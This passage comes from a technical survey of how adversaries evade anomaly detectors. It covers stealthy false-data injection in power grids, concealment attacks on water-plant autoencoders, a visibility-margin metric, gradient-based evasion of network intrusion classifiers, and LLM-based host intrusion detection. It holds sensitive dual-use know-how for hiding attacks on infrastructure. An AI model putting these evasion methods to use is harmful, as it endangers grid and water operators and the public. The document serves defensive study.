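In the first row, the three readings differ from their average by 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, so the residual has length √(0.67² + 0.33² + 0.33²) = 0.82. In the last row, the residual is zero even though the estimate is wrong by one unit. Adding the same amount to all three readings is a blind direction, a combined change of inputs that leaves the residual unchanged.

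If a tester adds random errors to the three meters, the combined error will almost never lie exactly along the blind direction. On average, two thirds of a random error's squared length goes into the residual, so a large random error nearly always raises an alarm.

The attacker must know H and control every meter that the false change affects. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) varied how much the attacker knew about a simulated grid with 14 buses, a standard test case. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that contradicted one another. The residual fell to the level of ordinary noise only when the attacker knew the whole grid.

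Real grids follow nonlinear equations, so an attack designed with the linear model may still raise an alarm. An attacker who has the nonlinear model h can avoid this by picking a false state x′ and adding h(x′) − h(x) to the readings. In the 14-bus simulation, this attack moved one estimated angle by 4° without raising any alarms. The suspicion score averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack. The attack also worked on a simulated 118-bus grid, where the score stayed at 417, below the threshold of 539.

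In the water plant, a lower threshold reduced the undetected impact but caused more false alarms. Feng, Lan and Shang (2025), in *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, found the same trade-off in a simulated system of three connected tanks. They designed detectors to minimise the harm from undetected attacks under a limit on false alarms, and a stricter limit generally allowed more harm. They first split each attack into a part that affects the residual and a part that does not, and set the second part to zero. Their measure of harm therefore leaves out blind directions, in which an attack can grow without limit and stay undetected at any threshold.

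### Concealing a real disturbance

Many newer detectors learn from normal operation how the readings vary together, instead of using a matrix H. A common type uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. After training on normal readings, it reproduces similar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The suspicion score is the squared difference between each reading and its reproduction, averaged over all sensors.

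*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) is an early systematic test of reconstruction-based detectors against adaptive attackers. The attacker has already disturbed a water network and wants to hide the disturbance by altering the sensor readings that the detector receives. The two datasets were WADI, with 82 sensors from a test plant in Singapore, and BATADAL, with 43 from a simulated water network. On WADI, an autoencoder detector had 97% accuracy and a 1% false-alarm rate, and it detected 68% of the time steps under attack.

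The strongest attacker knew the detector's internal calculations. At each time step, it took the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tried values from that sensor's normal range, and kept the one that lowered the score most. It repeated this with the next sensor until the score fell below the threshold. Changing the readings of only 4 of the 82 sensors reduced the detection rate from 68% to 12%. Four were probably enough because the score is an average, so reducing a few very large errors can bring it below the threshold.

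A simpler attack replays readings from an earlier, normal day. Replaying readings from all 43 sensors in the simulated network reduced the detection rate from 60% to zero. Replaying only some of them usually raised more alarms than not hiding the attack, because the old readings contradicted the live ones. The same is true of the three meters, where changing one creates a residual but changing all three does not. The choice of sensors also matters. When the attacker replayed readings from every sensor attached to one controller, the detection rate in the simulated network fell to 36%.

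Erba and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew only the detector's general type. This attacker recorded normal readings, trained a separate autoencoder on them and passed the disturbed readings through it to make them look normal. If the attacker could alter all the sensors, the detection rate fell to 14% in the simulated network and 31% on the WADI data. The method also worked against two other kinds of neural network. In a live trial at the plant, the detector caught four of five disturbances when they weren't hidden and none when either attack concealed them.

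These experiments measure how well particular attacks work. An operator with 82 sensors would also want to know, before anyone has built an attack, which combinations of sensors are dangerous, and there are 88,560 possible combinations of three.

### Evidence per unit of harm

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quick calculation of the visibility margin, the least evidence an attacker must reveal to the detector for each unit of harm. Harm here means a change in a decision that depends on the sensors, such as whether a machine's cooler needs repair.

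Suppose the attacker controls a certain set of sensors and makes a list of small changes b to them. The detector's residual then changes by about Jb, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each part of the residual to each change. The output that determines the decision changes by about u·b, where u contains the sensitivity of that output to each change. The visibility margin is

Γ = min ‖Jb‖, subject to u·b = 1.

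It has a closed form, so nobody has to search for the minimum:

Γ = 1 / √(uᵀA⁺u), where A = JᵀJ.

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which is the ordinary inverse when A has one. If noise in the parts of the residual is unequal or correlated, with covariance Ω, A becomes JᵀΩ⁻¹J and the length of Jb needs the same weighting. The formula does not apply if some combination of changes affects the decision but not the residual. The margin is then zero, and the attacker has a harmful blind direction. Otherwise, the changes that reveal the least are proportional to A⁺u.

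The last column of the three-meter table lists visibility margins. If the decision depends on the estimate itself, the margin is 2.45 when the attacker controls one meter, 1.22 with two and zero with all three. Securing any one meter therefore keeps the margin at 1.22 or above.

The margin depends on the decision as well as on the detector. Suppose an attacker can make two changes, and the residual responds fully to the first but only weakly to the second:

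J = diag(1, 0.01).

One decision depends only on the first change, so u = (1, 0). Moving this decision by one unit adds 1 to the residual, so its margin is 1. Another decision depends only on the second change, so u = (0, 1). Since A = diag(1, 0.0001) and A⁺ = diag(1, 10,000), its margin is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If the alarm sounds when the residual has changed by 0.05, the attacker can move the first decision by 0.05 units and the second by 5, as long as the changes can be that large. The detector and its detection rate for random changes are the same in both cases.

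Even slight dependence on a poorly monitored direction can greatly reduce the margin. With u = (1, 0.1), the margin is about 0.1, a tenth of the margin for a decision that ignores the second change.

### The hydraulic rig

Chebolu and colleagues tested the margin on recordings from a hydraulic test rig. The data cover 2,205 work cycles and 17 sensor channels, with five summary figures per channel, such as the mean and maximum. Four models use these figures to assess the condition of the cooler, a valve, the pump and the accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure. The attacker can scale a channel's readings, add a constant to them, or do both.

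The detector finds combinations of sensor readings that hardly vary in normal operation and raises an alarm if they change. With eight such combinations, it had a false-alarm rate of 3.18% and flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. It looks fairly good by these measures.

Chebolu and colleagues then calculated the margin for each of the four decisions with sets of one to four channels. In 64.7% of these pairings, the detector was blind to first order, meaning that some small combined change would affect the decision without affecting the residual. With four combinations or fewer, the figure was at least 98.9%, mostly because the possible changes can outnumber the parts of the residual. For example, an attacker with three channels has six possible changes, but the residual has at most four parts. This does not explain the result for eight combinations, since no set allows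 more than eight changes, so some changes must have had overlapping effects on the residual.

When the detector used all 85 combinations, there were no blind pairs, but it may still miss changes that produce only a small response. The full residual includes combinations that vary a lot in normal operation, so operators need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

The margin also shows how weak the response can be in a direction that is not exactly blind. The next table covers one pair of channels, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor. Harm is the change an attack caused in each model's output, in standardised units.

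| Decision about | Visibility margin | Harm from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler | 0.000169 | 0.0008 |
| Pump | 0.00000231 | 0.0185 |
| Valve | 0.000000573 | 0.0794 |
| Accumulator | 0.000000371 | 0.1301 |

All four rows have the same detector and channels, so a measure that ignores the decision would give them the same value. The accumulator's margin is about 450 times smaller than the cooler's, and the harm is about 160 times larger. None of these rows counts as blind, although a row with a margin of less than a millionth is practically blind. The 64.7% therefore leaves out some pairs that are nearly as bad as the blind ones.

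Chebolu and colleagues then ran full attacks on one or two channels. Attacks along the margin's direction made a faulty machine appear healthier in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, depending on the data split. Attacks along the direction that changes the residual least, chosen without considering the decision, did so in 5.1% to 7.3%. The margin attacks also raised more alarms, typically in 49% of cases compared with 37%, but they still caused more errors without an alarm in four of the five splits, mainly when the changes were small.

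An attacker does not need an exact copy of the system. Chebolu and colleagues designed attacks on substitute models with the same architecture, some trained on only a tenth of the data. These attacks kept 37% to 100% of the original harm and hardly affected the real detector's residual. Attacks designed on substitutes with a different architecture kept 57%.

To test whether the detector's many blind pairs resulted from its simple linear design, Chebolu and colleagues repeated the analysis on GDN and TranAD, two neural networks that monitor many sensors at once. Neither had an exactly blind direction among 128 combinations of channels and decisions, but their margins ranged from less than 0.01 to more than 1,000. Depending on the training run, targeted attacks succeeded without an alarm in 24 to 34 combinations for GDN and 24 to 39 for TranAD.

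### Choosing what to check first

Operators can use the margin to decide which sets of sensors to inspect first. Calculating the margin once takes about 85 microseconds, roughly a seventieth of the time needed to search for an actual attack.

To test this use, Chebolu and colleagues searched for attacks in 680 cases, each a different combination of channel set, decision and machine state. In 94 cases, they found an attack that made the machine appear healthier without raising an alarm. They then ranked the cases by several methods and counted how many of these failures an inspector would find.

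| Ranking method | Failures found in 10 checks | In 25 | In 50 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Distance to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Sensitivity of the decision alone | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Visibility margin | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The figures are medians over the five data splits. The zero failures found in random order probably exaggerates the margin's advantage, because about 14% of the cases were failures, so ten random checks should find one or two on average.

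The more serious challenge comes from the third row, which ranks cases by the length of u, a measure of how strongly the decision responds to the attacker's changes. This simpler method doesn't use the detector, yet it found as many failures as the margin in ten checks, and the two stayed within one failure of each other after that. If the residual is equally sensitive to all changes, the two rankings are identical. The evidence therefore gives little reason to prefer the margin for ranking cases, but the margin does identify the direction that the detector monitors poorly, which helps an engineer decide what to add.

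Adding an independent check cannot lower the margin. Chebolu and colleagues applied this to a second data set, in which a model predicts crop yields from rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, fertiliser use and acreage. Of the 31 possible sets of these sources, six gave an attacker a harmful blind direction. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced this to two, and a check on acreage removed all of them. Earlier researchers had similarly chosen which power-grid meters to protect so that no undetectable attack remained.

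The margin is a local, first-order measure, so it describes only very small changes around one operating condition. On the crop data, the evidence that an attacker had to reveal for a small effect typically differed from the margin's prediction by about 5%. For larger changes, the residual and the decision may respond in ways that J and u do not describe.

The formula also leaves out how large the attacker's changes would have to be and how close the score already is to the alarm threshold. On the hydraulic rig, shifting a decision by one unit along the least visible direction typically required changes of total size 11.4, but many of the tested attacks were limited to 0.5. At that limit, the attacker could move the decision by only about 0.04 units. There may therefore be no harmful attack even when the margin is low, and a large attack that exploits nonlinear behaviour may still be possible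 at a high margin.

These omissions matter when operators compare different situations. Across all machine states and attacks combined, the rank correlation between margin and harm was only −0.075, where −1 would mean that harm always rises as the margin falls. Chebolu and colleagues therefore use the margin to choose what to test, not as a probability of failure.

### Evasion on a simulated grid

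A grid detector can use inputs other than the residual. Hoque and colleagues compared three kinds of input in the 14-bus simulation and set each detector to a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

| Input to the detector | Disrupted messages caught | Crude false values caught | Attacks with a = Hc caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network messages | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residual | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

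False alarms alone would produce the rates of 6% and 7%, so combining the two inputs does not help detect a = Hc. Recordings of real control traffic gave a similar result for network messages. A detector that read only message headers caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports but 11% of those that changed a value inside a message. The headers do not contain the value, so such a detector cannot check it.

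Hoque and colleagues also trained a classifier on the meter readings themselves, with equal numbers of normal samples and samples altered by a = Hc. Its macro-F1 was 0.97. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, normal and attacked, and the F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and detection rate. The classifier presumably scored well because some of the false states were unusual, even though every reading was consistent with the others.

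Then they let the attacker adapt. A search program tried many false changes c, kept the one the classifier rated least suspicious, and repeated the process from there for eight generations. Every attack still had the form a = Hc, so the readings matched a physically possible state of the simulated grid. Macro-F1 fell to 0.33. A classifier that labels every sample as normal would also score 0.33 if half the samples were attacks (F1 of 0.67 for the normal class and 0 for the attacked class), so the search seems to have hidden nearly every attack.

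However, this result does not measure how much harm the hidden attacks could do. The search limits the size of the false change but sets no minimum, so it could succeed with changes that hardly matter. A further experiment, on a grid where some lines had no meters, is more informative because the attacker had to shift one part of the state by a meaningful amount. The classifier's macro-F1 was 0.89 before the attack, and its detection rate under attack was 26%.

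Retraining the classifier on attacks of the form a = Hc, including some that the search had found, doubled its detection rate to 53%, but it still missed almost half of the attacks. Retraining also lowered its macro-F1 without an adaptive attacker from 0.89 to 0.84.

Hoque and colleagues tested another defence, randomized smoothing, on real recordings of a small grid and its network traffic, which covered normal operation and five types of attack. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. It raised macro-F1 under an adaptive attack from 0.67 to 0.80. The adaptive attack changed the classifier's inputs directly, whether or not a real grid could produce them, so these scores are not comparable with those from the simulation.

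The smoothed classifier had a false-alarm rate of 9.1%. It made a decision every half second, so it would raise a false alarm about every 5.5 seconds. Hoque and colleagues present this rate as a drawback of smoothing, but most of the false alarms may have occurred without it. In another test on the same recordings, the classifier without smoothing labelled 9% of normal samples as attacks.

Even the classifier's performance on unaltered recordings is uncertain. Its macro-F1 was 0.96 when Hoque and colleagues shuffled the samples before splitting them into training and test sets, but averaged 0.88 when they trained on earlier samples and tested on later ones. Each type of attack also came from a separate recording, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the recording instead of the attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat its scores as upper bounds.

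### Comparing the estimate with normal operation

A more promising defence against a = Hc is to check whether the estimated state is one the grid normally reaches. Customer demand and the physics of the grid make many voltage angles move together. In the nonlinear 14-bus simulation, the state consists of 27 numbers, but six combinations of them were enough to describe normal operation. Hoque and colleagues' "manifold test" measures how far each estimate lies from the states that these six combinations can produce, and adds up the excess over time, as CUSUM does.

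The manifold test was compared with a test that forecasts the next estimate from the recent trend and accumulates the forecast errors. The forecasting test catches sudden shifts, but an attacker can evade it by shifting the estimate slowly, because the forecast adapts to the false trend. The manifold test responds to the size of the shift, regardless of its speed.

| Shift per step | Forecasting test, 14 buses | Manifold test, 14 buses | Forecasting test, 118 buses | Manifold test, 118 buses |
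|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

Each percentage is the share of 50 simulated attacks that triggered an alarm. The manifold test's advantage does not come from raising more false alarms. On the larger grid, the manifold test raised a false alarm in 1.1% of normal runs, compared with 6.7% for the forecasting test.

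On the smaller grid, the manifold test's distance from normal operation became clearly unusual once the false shift reached about 0.36°. The ordinary residual check had allowed a shift of 4° and would have allowed more, because it sets no limit in that direction. The manifold test therefore limits the damage such an attack can do. The limit is probably higher on the larger grid, where the test missed about half of the slowest attacks, but Hoque and colleagues did not measure it there.

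The manifold test also has blind directions. An attacker who changes several angles together, in the same proportions as a normal change in demand, can stay close to the states that the test accepts. This restricts the attacker, because when a single angle is shifted in the 14-bus grid, on average 88% of the shift's squared size lies outside the normal combinations. The simulations did not include an attacker who searched for the best coordinated shift. They also used artificial demand, and real demand may vary in more ways. Allowing more combinations would reduce false alarms, but the test would also accept more false states. When Hoque and colleagues allowed all 27 combinations, the test could not detect anything.

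## Three network intrusion classifiers under attack

The grid classifier performed well until an attacker searched for false states that it would accept. That test only compared performance with and without the search. Testers learn more if they gradually give the attacker more freedom and record the detector's performance at each step. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested three network traffic classifiers this way in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*.

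Their data set contains about 1.2 million flows from a network of internet-connected devices. A flow is a summary of one connection between two machines, described here by 30 features such as its duration and number of packets. Each flow is labeled either "normal" or as one of 11 types of attack. Raj and colleagues trained the classifiers on 80% of the flows and tested them on the other 246,283.

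The first classifier is a random forest, in which at least 100 decision trees vote on the label. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a learned cut-off. The second is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network designed for sequences. Raj and colleagues call the third a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type that scans its input for local patterns.

The names "CNN" and "LSTM" are misleading. The "CNN" has six fully connected layers and no convolution, and the LSTM receives each flow as a sequence of length one, so its memory is unused. The results are therefore little evidence about the effects of convolution or memory.

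### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a neural network reduces its loss, which is a measure of its error. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows how the loss would change if each feature increased slightly. An attacker with a copy of the network can use this gradient to find changes to the input that increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

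x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

Here x is the original flow, L is the loss, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any feature may change. Each feature moves up or down by ε, whichever increases the loss.

Raj and colleagues first rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.01 allows a change of a hundredth of a standard deviation. They describe this as 1% of the feature's range, but it is usually less, because most ranges span several standard deviations.

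Such small changes can matter because they add up. Suppose a score is the sum of 30 features, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Moving every feature by 0.01 in the harmful direction changes the score by 0.30, while moving each by the same amount in a random direction typically changes it by only about 0.05.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step moves a feature more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to that limit. Raj and colleagues used 40 steps of size ε/4. PGD is usually stronger than FGSM because the most harmful direction can change as the input changes.

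A random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, so Raj and colleagues used a transfer attack. They altered the flows to fool the CNN and then gave those altered flows to the forest.

### How accuracy declines

| Attack | ε | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.06% | 99.36% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
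| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest's accuracy falls by 73 percentage points at the smallest attack budget (ε) and barely changes at larger ones. The CNN's accuracy starts slightly lower, is still 95.48% at ε = 0.01 under FGSM, and falls to about 50% at ε = 0.1. The response property here is how gradually performance declines as the attack gets stronger.

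Raj and colleagues recommend the CNN for networks that face this kind of attack. Only their results at the smallest budget support this, since the LSTM was slightly more accurate at both larger budgets under both attacks. Those gaps are at most 3.7 points and come from a single random seed. They may not persist after retraining, given how much the image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues varied under stress.

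Three budgets are also too few to show the shape of the forest's decline. It might be gradual between 0 and 0.01.

The forest's accuracy settles close to that of a classifier that labels every flow as normal. Normal flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so such a classifier would have an accuracy of 26.9% and an average F1, weighted by class size, of 0.114. At ε = 0.01 under FGSM, the forest had 26.8% and 0.116. It may therefore have labelled almost every altered flow as normal, which would mean it missed almost every attack. But Raj and colleagues report that the forest also failed on normal traffic, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

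### Errors that do not help the attacker

Accuracy over 12 labels differs from the detection rate, because a classifier that mistakes a port scan for a ping sweep loses accuracy but still gives the operator an alarm. FGSM and PGD, as Raj and colleagues used them, push a flow towards any wrong label, so some of the errors are probably confusions between two types of attack.

Raj and colleagues also altered the normal flows in the test set. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has little reason to do this and often can't. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) changes only the attacker's traffic, which is more realistic and still lets testers count false alarms. For both neural networks that Raj and colleagues tested, the F1 score fell most for normal traffic, to about 0.2 at ε = 0.1 under FGSM. Evasions, meaning attacks labelled as normal, would lower that score, but so would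 false alarms on altered normal flows.

The decline differed greatly between types of attack. F1 fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an intruder probes a network for weak points, but by only 0.04% for brute-force password guessing under similar conditions. For UDP floods, which overwhelm a machine with traffic, F1 before the classifiers were attacked was 0.34 for the CNN, 0.52 for the LSTM and 0.97 for the forest, measured on 142 test flows. The CNN was therefore a poor choice for detecting UDP floods even without an adaptive attacker. The test set had only one ARP spoofing flow, which is too few to measure performance on that class.

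To explain these differences, Raj and colleagues calculated a "CLEVER score" for each class, which was below 1.5 for several reconnaissance classes and above 8 for brute force. CLEVER normally estimates the smallest input change that would alter a given classifier's prediction, but Raj and colleagues calculated the average distance between 100 flows of the same class. That distance does not depend on the classifier, so it cannot support their claim that reconnaissance is vulnerable under every architecture.

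### Flows that nobody could send

FGSM changes each feature separately, but the features of a real flow depend on one another. A flow with 10 packets in 2 seconds has a rate of 5 packets per second. If an attack raises the packet count and the duration but leaves the rate at 5, the three values may describe an impossible flow. The new packet count may also not be a whole number. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) makes the same objection to unconstrained changes, including those in its own experiments.

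Researchers call changes to the detector's input numbers feature-space attacks, and changes to the actual traffic problem-space attacks. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for the second kind:

- The attacker has a way to make the change.
- The altered traffic still does what the attacker wants.
- The change survives the detector's preprocessing.
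- The result looks plausible.

Feature-space tests can ignore all four, so their success rates tend to be too high.

A partial remedy is to restrict which features the attack may change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) sorts features by who controls them. Attackers directly control the number of packets they send. They can influence some statistics by repeating their behaviour over many flows, and the remote machine or the network determines the rest. Its test changes only what attackers directly control and recalculates any features that depend on it. Even so, the study does not claim that every altered record matches traffic someone could produce.

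Raj and colleagues let the attack change every feature. They argue that a budget of up to 0.1 corresponds to modest changes that an attacker could plausibly make, but later write that all their FGSM and PGD attacks would result in "broken network packet samples", which seems closer to the truth. The power-grid attacks of the form a = Hc met a stricter standard, since their false readings always matched a physically possible state of the simulated grid. The accuracies in the table measure how sensitive the three models are to small numerical changes, and real attackers might succeed much less often.

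### When the change disarms the attack

Even if an altered flow is possible, it may not count as an evasion, because the change may have removed what made it harmful. In *Understanding AI Methods for Intrusion Detection and Cryptographic Leakage*, Zilouchian, Chavez and Koch (2026) changed the features their classifier relied on most, moving their values in malicious records into the range of normal traffic. The detection rate fell from about 99% to 34%. One of these features was the number of bytes sent, and a flooding attack that sends a normal amount of data is no longer a flood. Zilouchian and colleagues did not check whether the altered records still described attacks.

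*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* uses a similar method that moves each attack flow towards the average normal flow. At full strength, the altered features of every attack flow equal the normal average. No detector could identify the attacks from those features, and it is unclear whether one should.

*A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) uses a water-supply example to explain the problem. An attacker closes the valves to cut off an area, which changes the valve settings from 1 (open) to 0 (closed). A program then alters the record until the detector accepts it. If the program changes the settings back to 1, the detector is right to accept the record, because the water is flowing again. Counting this as an evasion would penalise the detector for a correct answer.

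Perales Gómez and colleagues used additional models to check whether adversarial samples were harmless. They trained two detectors, a true one-dimensional CNN and an LSTM, on data from a simulated chemical plant, then altered anomalous samples in small steps until the detector labelled them as normal. Two tree-based models then classified each successful sample. If both also labelled it as normal, the researchers treated it as harmless and removed it. This removed about 15% of the samples for the CNN and 10% for the LSTM.

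They then measured the size of the change relative to the original sample, ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖. A larger value means the attacker had to change the sample more. The median was 1.11 for the CNN and 0.60 for the LSTM. Without the filter, both detectors appeared about twice as robust, presumably because the harmless samples had changed the most.

The filter can make mistakes, since its two judges had F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.78, lower than the 0.98 and 0.93 of the detectors they were checking. It may also have removed some real evasions that all the models misclassified.

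The measure also leaves out every sample that the attack failed to disguise. Before filtering, the attack disguised 75% of the 4 million anomalous samples from the CNN and 66% from the LSTM. After filtering, the figures were 64% for the CNN and 60% for the LSTM. The attack needed larger changes to fool the CNN but succeeded against it slightly more often, so testers should report both the size of the changes and the success rate.

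### Features that may give away the label

Raj and colleagues used flow features that include each flow's identifier and time, both converted to numbers. If each type of attack was recorded in its own session, these features could reveal the label, a risk also present in the grid recordings that Hoque and colleagues used. Raj and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, so it remains an inference.

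*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model trained on only the ports, network addresses and timestamps in the Kitsune data set. Its F1 of 0.984 was suspiciously high for so little information. The timestamp was its most important feature because the data set joins separate recordings, one for each attack. Without the timestamp, F1 fell to 0.662. A second data set with timestamps did not have this problem, so timestamps do not always reveal the label.

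As a precaution, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) removes flow identifiers, timestamps, ports and addresses before training, while *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) removes record identifiers and tests timestamps as a separate group of features.

Such a leak could explain both the forest's near-perfect accuracy and its sudden failure. A few cut-offs on the timestamp would separate the recording sessions. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 would shift a flow by about 14 minutes, which could move it into a different session. Real attackers cannot change the defender's clock, so this weakness would not help them. However, the neural networks had the same features and declined more slowly, so the explanation works only if the forest relied more heavily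 on the timestamp.

Importance scores are not enough to show how much the suspect features matter, so the models should be retrained without those features and attacked again. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, found that one feature had by far the highest importance score in XGBoost, a detector made of boosted trees. Removing that feature and retraining changed F1 by only about 0.00002, because other features carried the same information.

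### Which architecture is sturdier

Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's failure to its sharp cut-offs, which a tiny change can cross. They argue that neural networks have smoother boundaries, which take larger changes to cross. The forest does have sharp cut-offs, but other studies do not support a general preference for neural networks.

*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) compared neural networks with linear regression on a simulated chemical plant. Each model predicted the readings of five critical sensors, such as the reactor's pressure sensor, from the plant's other sensors and control signals. An attacker who knew everything about the detector looked for the largest false reading that would not raise an alarm.

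The neural networks predicted sensor readings more accurately than the linear model, but they tended to let larger false readings through undetected, often much larger. Averaging the two kinds of model did not solve the problem. The true gap between them may be wider, because Ghafouri and colleagues could calculate the best attack exactly for the linear model but only approximate it for the neural networks. They also reduced the impact of undetected attacks on the linear detector without changing its architecture. To keep the total number of false alarms about the same, they lowered the thresholds for the sensors where an attack did the most damage and raised them where it did the least.

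This study challenges the preference for neural networks but not the claim that forests are fragile, because it did not include a random forest. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) does challenge that claim. It tests intrusion detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a common set of network flows, and lets the attacker change only the features an attacker could control. A random forest and XGBoost both held up well against an exact search, which either finds an evasion within the budget or proves that there is none.

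Two neural networks, a one-dimensional CNN and the FT-Transformer (designed for tabular data), did well up to ε = 0.2, where they still detected 90.9% and 94.6% of attacks, respectively, in the worst case. At ε = 0.5, the results depended heavily on the attack method.

| Attack at ε = 0.5 | Detected by the CNN | Detected by the FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the detector itself | 22.0% | 82.4% |
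| SimBA, a search that changes one feature at a time | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Attack transferred from another model | 75.8% | 97.4% |

Changes of the same size in random directions lowered detection by at most a few points, so the direction of the attack caused most of the decline.

The last row makes the forest's result in the study by Raj and colleagues look odd. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than attacks on the detector itself. The forest faced only transferred attacks, yet it lost 73 points at the smallest budget. Perhaps almost any small change would have had the same effect. Raj and colleagues describe a random-noise test that could have checked this but do not report its figures.

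Both studies may be right about their own conditions. A forest could withstand changes to features an attacker controls and still fail when a timestamp moves slightly. The studies' perturbation budgets are not directly comparable because they apply to different features. Other researchers have evaded tree-based detectors with attacks designed for trees, so the exact search is good evidence about two particular models but weaker evidence about trees in general.

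The comparison by Perales Gómez and colleagues also does not establish which type of neural network withstands attacks better. Their CNN had about five times as many adjustable parameters as their LSTM, and they trained only the CNN with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to make it less dependent on any one feature. Size or training could explain the difference as well as architecture could. A buyer would do better to test the particular detector on offer than to choose by type.

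### Whether the explanation stays the same

A small change to an input can alter the apparent reasons for a detector's classification without changing the classification itself. This matters to analysts who use those reasons to decide how to respond to an alarm. Tolay measured this effect with SHAP, which divides a model's output among the input features to show how much each contributed.

Tolay tested three tree-based detectors of attacks on internet-connected devices. Their accuracy was between 98.1% and 98.4% on a test set with equal numbers of normal and attack flows. Tolay added slight random noise to nine continuous features of 100 flows. A changed flow counted only if the detector's verdict stayed the same and its confidence changed by no more than 0.05. Tolay then compared the five most important features before and after the change, measuring overlap as the number of features on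 both lists divided by the number on either. Replacing one of the five features gives an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

| Detector | Average overlap of the top five features | Average change in the contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The last column is a relative measure in which 0 means no change. By both measures, the random forest had the steadiest explanations and XGBoost the least steady, although XGBoost's overall ranking of the features changed little. In a typical comparison, XGBoost replaced one of its top five features and the other two detectors replaced none. For all three, the contributions changed more for attack flows, which analysts most need to understand, than for normal ones.

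These results come from one data set and only 100 flows, and the noise was random. An attacker who looked for changes that alter the explanation could probably have a larger effect. An explanation can also be steady without being useful. For example, if a detector recognised attacks by their recording session, the timestamp could appear in its explanations every time.

The random forest's explanations were steady but slow to compute. Explaining 5,000 verdicts took about 701 seconds for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost on the same computer, so an operator with heavy traffic might be able to explain only some of the forest's alarms.

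## Host intrusion detectors on noisier system logs

Host intrusion detectors look for break-ins by monitoring what programs do inside a computer. Two detectors that perform alike on one computer's logs may perform very differently on another's if the second computer's ordinary activity is more varied. This problem is common, and it can occur even when no one has adapted an attack to the detectors. The attackers in the following studies sometimes tried to stay hidden, but they did not design their attacks around the detectors.

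### What the detector reads

An operating system can log every action a program takes, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a network address. A single log entry rarely reveals an attack. In one recorded intrusion, a web server wrote a file called vUgefal to a temporary folder, and a process (a running program) of the same name then read the computer's list of user accounts. Either action could be harmless, but the two together are suspicious.

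A provenance graph shows such combinations. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are the logged actions that link them. Most detectors that use these graphs learn from a period of normal activity.

A language model can judge the logs without this training, because it has already read about cyberattacks. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *HIDBench*, tested nine models in four steps:

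1. The researchers cut a window from the log that contains the attack and equally long periods before and after it.
2. The model reads the command lines in the window and lists those that look malicious.
3. A program collects everything within a few steps of these commands in the provenance graph and writes it out as text.
4. The model describes the attack and names the suspicious processes, files and addresses, with a majority vote over three answers.

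The vote matters more for some models than for others. With a single answer, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did little better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.6 was already stable.

### More false alarms on the newer logs

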